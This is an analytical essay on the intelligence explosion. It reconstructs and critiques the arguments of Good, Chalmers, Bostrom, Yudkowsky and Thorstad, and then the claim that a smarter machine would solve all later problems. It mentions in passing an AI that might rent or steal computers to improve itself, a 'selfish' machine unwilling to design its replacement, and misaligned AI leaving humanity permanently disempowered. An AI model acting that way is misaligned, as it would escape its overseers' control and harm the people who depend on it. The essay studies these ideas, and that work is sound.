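# The intelligence explosion and the claim that a system smarter than its makers would solve all later problems

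## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea came from

An intelligence explosion is a large and rapid acceleration in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI's own work on improving AI. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, so a system that is good at intellectual work can help design its successor, which can then help design the next. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether or not humans still take part in it. Many writers expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. This definition concerns only performance, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) pointed out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences.

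### History of the idea

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

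This passage takes up a few lines of a long paper that is mostly about how brains, and perhaps machines, store and recall meaning. Good held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and the paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He found it curious that the point came up so seldom outside science fiction. One of his examples was B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but he argued that twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

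Good had already made the argument, and used the word "explosion", in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a research lecture for IBM. He wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Others had come close to the idea earlier. Turing (1951) considered machines that learn in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes his expectation that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In the quoted lines, Turing predicts that machines will quickly overtake people, but he does not describe a machine that designs a better one.

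In lectures of 1949, which Muehlhauser also quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann did describe machines that build more complex machines. He said that below a critical level of complexity an automaton can produce only simpler automata, but above it the process can become "explosive". In Good's account, a clever designer improves the machines. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann's automata would instead gain complexity through heritable mutations in a tape of instructions, much as organisms evolve.

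Von Neumann is also usually credited with the word "singularity" in this context, though the evidence is slightly thin. In the memorial essay *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam did not say which of them used the phrase, and the conversation as he reported it was not about machine intelligence.

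The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made that connection popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean a point past which existing models of the world stop working, so his term describes a limit on prediction rather than a quantity that becomes infinite. He also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

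From the 2000s the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, worked on the idea. It said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and it aimed to make the consequences good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found the institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paragraph and treats the explosion as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought concern about the consequences of an explosion to a much wider readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

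Researchers at the large AI companies now discuss the intelligence explosion under their own names. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) comes from Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, is a co-author. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced models, signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, read the letter as a claim that these companies are close to automating their research fully. The letter does not measure how close they are, and employees may overestimate what their company is about to do.

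### How AI systems are trained and improved

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers start with more or less random numbers and feed the network an enormous amount of text. At each step, the network predicts the next fragment, and the training program measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network can write fluently and answer questions. Developers then train it further, often on tasks a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test, and reinforce the behaviour that succeeds.

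Developers who want a better model can train it with more computing power, find more or better data, or invent a better method. Adding computing power is the most predictable option, because scaling laws link the amount of training computation to performance, and AI companies have bought more chips as a result. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, says that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

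Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure in the paper, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, became 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026, which is a doubling about every nine months. The measure is narrow, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also consider practical abilities and whether the gain from a method depends on the size of the model.

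AI companies divide their computing power, which the field calls compute, among three uses. Training compute produces new models. Experimental compute is used to test ideas before anyone commits to a large training run. Inference compute runs finished models, whether for customers or for the company's own research. A better algorithm does not create any chips, so a company with a fixed stock that wants to run more AI researchers must take the compute from its customers, its experiments or its next model.

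In the subject's central loop, higher algorithmic efficiency yields a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps to find the next gain in efficiency. Economists describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. If one per cent more research labour brings half a per cent more improvement per month, the elasticity is 0.5. A related quantity, the return to research, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

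### Five claims that often run together

The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research, which has been true for years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a 2016 project in which AI found better procedures for training neural networks, a 2022 project in which it found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and the current use of AI to write code for new AI systems. Such help need not change the pace of progress much. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies contribute in some way to their own improvement.

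Full automation of AI research is a much stronger condition, in which AI can do all the work of improving AI. (A company might still employ human researchers, because regulation required it or because habits change slowly.) Automation looks so consequential because software can be copied. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, told Transformer, for *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies at that level. Even with full automation, though, progress can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

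Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. The definition holds these fixed because companies have been adding staff and chips rapidly, and acceleration that depends on those additions is not self-sustaining. Suppose that a company stops adding both, and that its algorithmic efficiency doubles in the next twelve months. If each later doubling also takes twelve months, progress is fast but does not accelerate. If the second doubling takes six months, the third four and the fourth three (twelve divided by the number of the doubling), progress accelerates for as long as the pattern lasts.

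Singular growth is more extreme because, in the mathematical model, it reaches infinity at a finite date. The company in the example never reaches infinity, because its doublings get shorter but still add up to an unlimited time. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, the intervals of twelve, six, three and so on months would sum to twenty-four months, and by then efficiency would have passed every finite level. Nothing physical does this, so an infinity in a model is best read as a sign that the model has left out some limit. Forethought adds that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per turn of the loop shrinks towards zero. If each turn takes a fixed time, this cannot happen, however fast the improvements grow.

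An intelligence explosion lies somewhere among these, and authors disagree about where. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, uses the term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Its September 2026 paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists among its authors Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues defined it as singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) describe capabilities rising rapidly to well past human performance. They decline to set a minimum speed because any threshold would be "fairly arbitrary".

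The difference is substantive. If AI systems made five years' worth of progress in six months and then levelled off for lack of chips, GovAI would call that an intelligence explosion and Cunningham and colleagues would not, though the world would have changed a good deal. This report uses GovAI's wider definition and calls the mathematical extreme "singular growth". Under that definition, even a conclusive argument against infinite growth would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

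### Loops through software, chips and the economy

How abruptly an intelligence explosion could happen depends on generation time, which is how long it takes for one AI system to help produce the next. This cycle is quickest when the improvement is in software. AI finds a better method, developers use it to train a new model, and the new model then helps with the research, running on chips the company already owns. Each cycle takes roughly as long as the experiments plus a training run, which today means weeks or months.

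AI could also improve the hardware. Hadshar and colleagues distinguish a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, from a chip production loop, in which it helps to make more of them. Both involve physical work. Engineers usually need years to test a new design, manufacture it and install the chips in data centres, and a new chip factory takes several years to build.

The loop through the wider economy is slower still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes AI raising economic output, which then finances further research. Customers must first find profitable uses for AI, and somebody must then spend the proceeds on laboratories, power stations and chips. Investors can shorten the wait by paying in advance for returns they expect, as they have been doing, but construction still takes time. A burst of software progress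 could therefore be over before the slower loops had responded.

### Measures and kinds of evidence

Three measures of AI progress recur in the debate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, commonly 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the speed or output of human researchers and engineers.

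No one has observed an intelligence explosion, so the evidence is indirect. Growth models can show under what conditions compounding would speed up or fade, but they need numbers from other sources. Some come from the history of research, which shows how much more effort each advance required when humans did nearly all the work. Studies of bottlenecks test whether waiting time or a shortage of compute or data would hold back even very capable AI systems doing research. Controlled experiments give the cleanest estimates of how much AI helps, but only for the people, tasks and tools in the experiment.

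AI companies' records describe the actual work, but the companies decide what to count and publish. Capability trends are easier to check from outside, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. Surveys, forecasts and interviews collect informed judgement, some of it from people with a stake in the answer. For example, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. According to the report, new data may not be enough to produce a consensus,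 because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and the same figures can be made to fit either view.

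## The argument that a smarter machine would design a still smarter one

Good gave his argument in a few sentences. Written out in steps, it goes as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at all intellectual activities (by definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
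5. The same reasoning applies to that better machine, and to each one after it.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good went straight from step 3 to step 6. Steps 4 and 5 are a reconstruction by the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010), and they make it easier to see where the argument needs more support. Good's definition compares a machine only with people, not with other machines. For the reasoning to repeat, every machine that is more intelligent than its maker must also be a better designer. Even if so, each improvement could be smaller than the one before, and an endless series of them might add up to very little. The steps also don't specify how long each design takes. If every generation needed ten years to design a slightly better one, few people would call that steady improvement an explosion.

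Good was most confident about this step. He wrote in 1965 that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and in 1959 he had used the word "clearly" for the same step.

In a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience applied the same reasoning to teaching. A superteacher would be someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2012) retold this parody in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on his article, and thought it should be taken seriously. He suggested that people may not know how to train a superteacher in the first place, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the pupil's brain may limit the process. Anyone who accepts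 Good's argument then has to explain why designing AI is different. One plausible difference is that an AI designer can enlarge or rebuild the system being improved, while a teacher cannot do this to a pupil's brain, but this removes only the last of the three obstacles.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

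1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these readings to be cautious, and he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, because people or machines may decide not to continue, or somebody may stop them. Good (1962) had already suggested one motivational defeater, a selfish machine that does not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed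 letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

The qualification does not answer every objection to the argument. Chalmers points out that if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be close to trivial. A war that closes the laboratories is a defeater, but if machines turn out to be unable to design much better machines, one of the premises is false.

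Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method that produces AI. If developers reach human level with a method they can readily improve, such as machine learning, further improvement should take them beyond that level. Biological reproduction, by contrast, creates human-level intelligence every day, but parents have no obvious way to refine the process so that it produces only geniuses. A more accurate brain emulation would also be no cleverer than the brain it copies, although researchers could experiment on it and perhaps learn how to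 build something better.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument in a more exact form. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its maker, and δ (delta) the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers defines each later system, AIₙ₊₁, as one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. If every system in the series creates the next, intelligence must eventually pass any given level. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller gains can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition excludes such a series, because every gain must be at least δ. This answers the objection as McDermott stated it, but someone still has to show that each system will create another that exceeds it by at least δ.

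Chalmers's version of the argument relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. It only has to hold for one type of system, over however many generations it takes to reach superintelligence. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

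### Three series that start with a 10 per cent gain

Suppose human designers have a design ability of 100 and build a machine with an ability of 110. The table shows what happens if each later gain is the same size as the one before it, half as large, or one and a half times as large.

| Generation | Gains of 10%, 10%, 10% ... | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% ... | Gains of 10%, 15%, 22.5% ... |
|---|---|---|---|
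| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 116 | 127 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 | 155 |
| 5 | 161 | 121 | 312 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 | about 54,900 |

When each gain is half the last, as in Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, every machine designs a better one and the series never stops, but ability never reaches 122 on a scale where the human level is 100. All the steps in Good's argument could be true of these machines and his conclusion still be false. When the gains grow instead, ability passes 10,000 in the ninth generation.

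The series with equal gains satisfies the proportionality thesis, and it passes 10,000 in the forty-ninth generation. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on how long each generation takes. Reaching that level would take about four years at one generation a month, or about half a century at one a year. Progress does not accelerate in percentage terms in either case. Proportionality therefore produces compounding, but not by itself the self-sustaining acceleration that most people mean by an intelligence explosion.

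Chalmers gets acceleration by adding a separate idea, the "speed explosion", which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of generations, each also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical law would stop this well short of infinity. The example also leaves out the time it takes to manufacture and install new chips.

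### Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty

Chalmers treats intelligence as a series of steps. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated it as a quantity that changes continuously, and this brings time into the argument from the start. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the formula as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort spent on improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. An intelligence explosion results if optimisation power stays high while recalcitrance stays low.

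Once a system can do its own design work, its optimisation power depends on its intelligence, which closes the loop. Let I stand for intelligence, and suppose that a system with twice the intelligence supplies twice the optimisation power. There are then three simple cases:

- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel. Intelligence grows by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.
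- If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of change is proportional to I. Growth is exponential, and the rate may be quite modest.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I². This is hyperbolic growth, a form of singular growth.

Bostrom used the last case. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. He did not expect intelligence to become literally infinite, but he argued that the transition to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years.

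The formula is close to a definition, so few people dispute it. The disagreement is about how recalcitrance changes as systems improve, which the formula does not specify.

### Yudkowsky's case from returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky asked a similar question in 2013 in the language of investment. If an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, how much does it get back, and can it reinvest the proceeds? He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. (He was explicit that he meant it as an illustration and not as an argument by analogy.)

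Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies away when k is below one and grows when it is above one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the neutrons that emerged at once had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether people can supervise a process can therefore depend on how long each generation takes, even when the return per generation is the same.

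Yudkowsky set out three positions on the equivalent number for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Solving most problems a little better takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that invests in itself soon gets almost nothing back.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate.
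- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one and each cycle is short. An AI can rewrite its own software, or rent or steal more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky defended the last of these, partly by citing human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more searching than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. He called this short version "incredibly oversimplified", but said he reached roughly the same conclusion in his fuller analysis.

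The comparison with chimpanzees is the more familiar form of the argument. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, yet only humans do science. A fairly small change in the brain seems to have made an enormous difference in ability. In *New report*, his post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and *Australopithecus* was probably better "software" and not a larger brain. If so, most of the gain came from the kind of change that an AI could make to itself without new hardware.

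He also recognised that, rather than humans being individually smarter than chimpanzees, the human lineage may have made a one-time gain, such as becoming able to accumulate knowledge across generations. If most of the gap between the species comes from accumulated knowledge, the comparison shows that there was a threshold, which an AI trained on human writing would already have passed. It does not show that small improvements to a brain keep bringing large gains in ability.

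Yudkowsky's remaining argument does not depend on fossils or apes. Farming, science and computers all paid returns to humanity, but nobody could use the returns to enlarge human brains, speed up neurons or change the brain's basic procedures. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than that of any human society. This is a reason to expect higher returns than humans have had. It does not show how high they would be, or for how long. The evolutionary evidence has a similar weakness, since it concerns the difficulty of improving brains by natural selection, and the difficulty for an engineer may follow a different curve. (Yudkowsky's paper has a section on how the two are related.)

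### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of these arguments. He is willing to assume that intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may come close to human level, and objects only to the claims about growth. He gives five reasons for doubt: such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits block some ways to grow, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacities behind it.

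Thorstad then asks whether Chalmers and Bostrom offer enough to overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis directly, but only briefly. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs and so to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. For example, he says a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human enabled Turing to produce a computer, rather than nothing of importance.

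In Thorstad's view, this is one observation from one moment in history. A sceptic can accept that the thesis held in Turing's time but deny that it will keep holding through many rounds of improvement. The moment also favours the thesis, because nobody had yet used up the easy ideas in computing. Thorstad adds that Chalmers has confused intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing them. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves.

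These criticisms seem right about the Turing example. Chalmers can still answer that he needs the thesis to hold only over a limited range, but he would then need evidence from more than one point in that range.

Thorstad argues that much of the detail in Bostrom's case supports it less than it appears to. Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three describe improvements that Thorstad accepts are likely: engineers might quickly refine the first brain emulation, AI systems might absorb far more knowledge, and they might run on more or better hardware. But he sees no reason to think these gains would be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might carry AI to superintelligence in one leap, and that AI systems might become good enough at general reasoning to use it to improve themselves. Thorstad regards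 these as restatements of the "core hope" behind the idea. That is a fair description of the appeal to general reasoning in particular, which repeats Good's argument.

Bostrom also supposed that the capacity of computer systems had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance had been falling as 1/I. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, because the chip industry needed more and more research to keep up that pace.

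### Why diminishing returns do not settle the matter

Growth does not necessarily slow down if improvements keep getting harder. Thorstad himself mentions that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns to research.

Part of the confusion comes from measuring recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, since a unit is an ever smaller fraction of a growing total. When recalcitrance falls as 1/I, each *doubling* of intelligence takes the same effort as the last, so the fall doesn't mean that ideas are becoming easier to find. Growth can be hyperbolic even if each doubling takes more effort than the last, as long as the amount of research that AI can do grows faster than the effort required.

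Suppose that every doubling in AI capability also doubles the amount of research AI does, and that each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes nine (twelve times 1.5, divided by two), and the one after that takes just under seven. The intervals keep shrinking by a quarter, so infinitely many doublings would take forty-eight months in total. If each doubling instead requires two and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals become twelve, fifteen and nearly nineteen months, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only when research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

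The example leaves out everything AI research needs besides AI labour, such as chips for experiments, so it is not a forecast. But it does show that a sceptic has to estimate *how quickly* research becomes harder, not just show that it does.

Thorstad is also arguing against a strong claim, that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense, with years of progress compressed into months, might go no further than that. His arguments make singular growth look much less plausible, but they have less force against a burst that lasts for a year or two and then fades.

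### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all write as if intelligence were a quantity that could be compared between systems. Many critics deny this, arguing that a mind can be assessed in many ways, none of which deserves to be called its intelligence. One complaint, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in an account of a talk by Chalmers, was that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ at all. His 2010 article does define them by comparison with humans, but it leaves open what is being compared.

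Chalmers replies that the argument needs only two capacities, even if intelligence is not a single quantity. He calls the first G, and a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G again. Programming ability is a plausible example. The second, H, is a capacity people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, that rises when G rises far enough. If humans can build a system with more G than they have, then G will explode and H will follow, unless something prevents it. The algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues measure could play a part similar to that of G, which may be one reason economists can discuss the subject without saying much about the nature of intelligence.

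The reply is good, but it narrows the conclusion. Chalmers concedes that it is a real question which abilities would rise together. He finds a link to scientific ability more plausible than a link to the ability to be happy, and he suspects that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom. A machine with little talent for something might still be able to design another machine that has that talent, which makes the link somewhat easier to defend. Even so, an explosion in programming ability would not automatically bring a similar increase in the ability to settle a war.

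The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Thorstad cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear increases in chess ratings, and he takes this as evidence that intelligence grows slowly. But the Elo scale used in chess is itself logarithmic, so each fixed step in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. Measured by those odds, the same improvement is exponential. Neither scale is the correct one. It is more useful to know how much a gain helps with the next round of design, which chess ratings do not measure.

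### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a different objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on its environment and culture, so a better brain alone does not add much capability. On this view, people's abilities come largely from the language, tools and institutions around them, and a machine that redesigned only its own "brain" would leave the main source of its abilities unchanged.

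Chalmers had responded to similar objections in 2012. Among the commentators on his article, Francis Heylighen stressed the importance of a body and Chris Nunn the importance of culture. Chalmers replied that if these are crucial to intelligence, developers can supply them. They could put the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. This would take more resources, but he thought the rest of the argument would still hold.

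This seems sufficient to answer the claim that machines could never become superintelligent, but it is weaker on the question of speed. If systems get better by acting in the world and learning from the results, each generation has to wait for those results, and a cleverer designer cannot shorten every wait. Chollet's point also partly supports the idea of an explosion. If human ability comes mostly from a culture in which many people share what they learn, a large population of AI systems that do the same might improve quickly even if no single one is remarkable.

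### Many contributors or one machine

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point against Yudkowsky in an online debate in late 2008. A later book collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and a summary by Kaj Sotala. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small contributions across a whole economy and seldom from one brilliant source. If AI improves that way, an AI that works on itself in isolation will fall behind a world of people and machines that trade ideas and tools.

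Yudkowsky tried to state this position fairly in his description of "intelligence combustion", although he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this view, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and the first machine equal to a human would not suddenly change that. AI would take over a growing share of the world's intellectual work as it became cheaper, and growth would speed up smoothly. In 1998 Hanson had estimated that an economy with machine workers might double in size every month to every year, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

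Yudkowsky replied with the argument about reinvestment. He said that a human economy grows as people exchange discoveries while their brains stay the same, so it is a poor guide to a system that can improve the brains themselves.

One can also accept most of what Hanson says about how progress happens and reply that the many contributors could themselves be AI systems. Chalmers made this point in 2012 in answer to McDermott's doubt that superintelligence is possible. He wrote that even if machines could never have much better algorithms than people, great speed and numbers might be enough. He imagined a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. In practice, a company could run a very large number of copies of a model about as good as its best researchers. Each copy would make the kind of small contribution that Hanson describes,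 without any single vast intellect.

This seems to be the strongest version of the argument, because it does not require anyone to describe an intellect far beyond the human. It does assume that many more researchers would produce much more research. Yudkowsky's sketch of the "fizzle" includes the opposite assumption, that the easy discoveries are gone and millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one.

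Singular growth requires returns that stay high enough and generations that keep getting shorter, both without end, and nobody defends that as a literal forecast. A shorter explosion requires only that AI's contribution to research grow faster than the difficulty of research, over enough quick cycles to produce several years' worth of progress. A sceptic can reject this by arguing that the difficulty grows faster than the contribution, or that research depends heavily on something extra AI labour cannot provide. Neither argument requires an upper limit to intelligence. Hanson's position needs a separate premise, that the important contributions will continue to come from all over the economy and cannot be reproduced inside one company. That premise could be true or false however fast AI progresses.

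## Could later problems be left to a smarter system?

Writers often quote Good's remark about the last invention as part of the intelligence explosion, but it is a separate argument with five steps of its own:

1. Solving a problem is intellectual work.
2. One day there will be a system that is better than people at all intellectual work.
3. That system will be available for whatever problems remain, and it will cooperate.
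4. So it will solve those problems at least as well as people could, and probably sooner.
5. So people will not need to work on them once the system exists, and much of the work they do on them beforehand will have been unnecessary.

This argument doesn't depend on a machine that designs a better machine. Fifty years of ordinary engineering could produce a system that is better than people at solving problems, available to them and cooperative, and they could hand their problems to it just as well. The previous section's doubts about repeated design therefore don't count against the argument. An intelligence explosion wouldn't be enough to support it either, since the resulting system might ignore people, or a single government might keep it to itself. Speed matters here mainly because fast progress leaves people less time to settle what they must before the system arrives.

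Step 4 does not quite follow from step 2. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of people work on cancer, and a machine that outperforms each of them might not outperform all of them together. Running many copies of the machine solves this problem, provided there are enough chips.

Bostrom has put the claim in much the same way as Good. Shah's interview *Nick Bostrom* quotes him calling AI the last invention people will ever need to make, and its arrival "a handing over of the baton". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe and reject a stronger view, which they say is common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, either developers fail to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals they intend) and humanity permanently loses power, or they succeed and use AI to solve everything else. Alignment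 would then be the only one of these problems that needs work now.

### Philosophy with a deadline

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the claim into advice for researchers. He began with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of something important and didn't do it. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* and defends the serious point behind the joke. A discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would have been, so its value is that of having the information sooner, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. If a superintelligence will answer the deep questions of mathematics and philosophy anyway, people can postpone them and focus on ensuring that they will have "competent successors".

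Suppose a superintelligence will arrive in fifteen years, and a mathematician is choosing between two projects. In the first, she proves a famous theorem in year five. Without her, other mathematicians would prove it in year thirty, but the machine would prove it in year fifteen, so she brings it forward by only ten years. If having the theorem is worth 1 unit a year, her proof is worth 10 units. In the second, she looks for a way to check whether the machine will follow instructions. An answer in year sixteen would be too late, because the machine would already be running. If her work raises the chance of an answer in time by one percentage point, and having it in time is worth 10,000 units, the project is worth 100 units.

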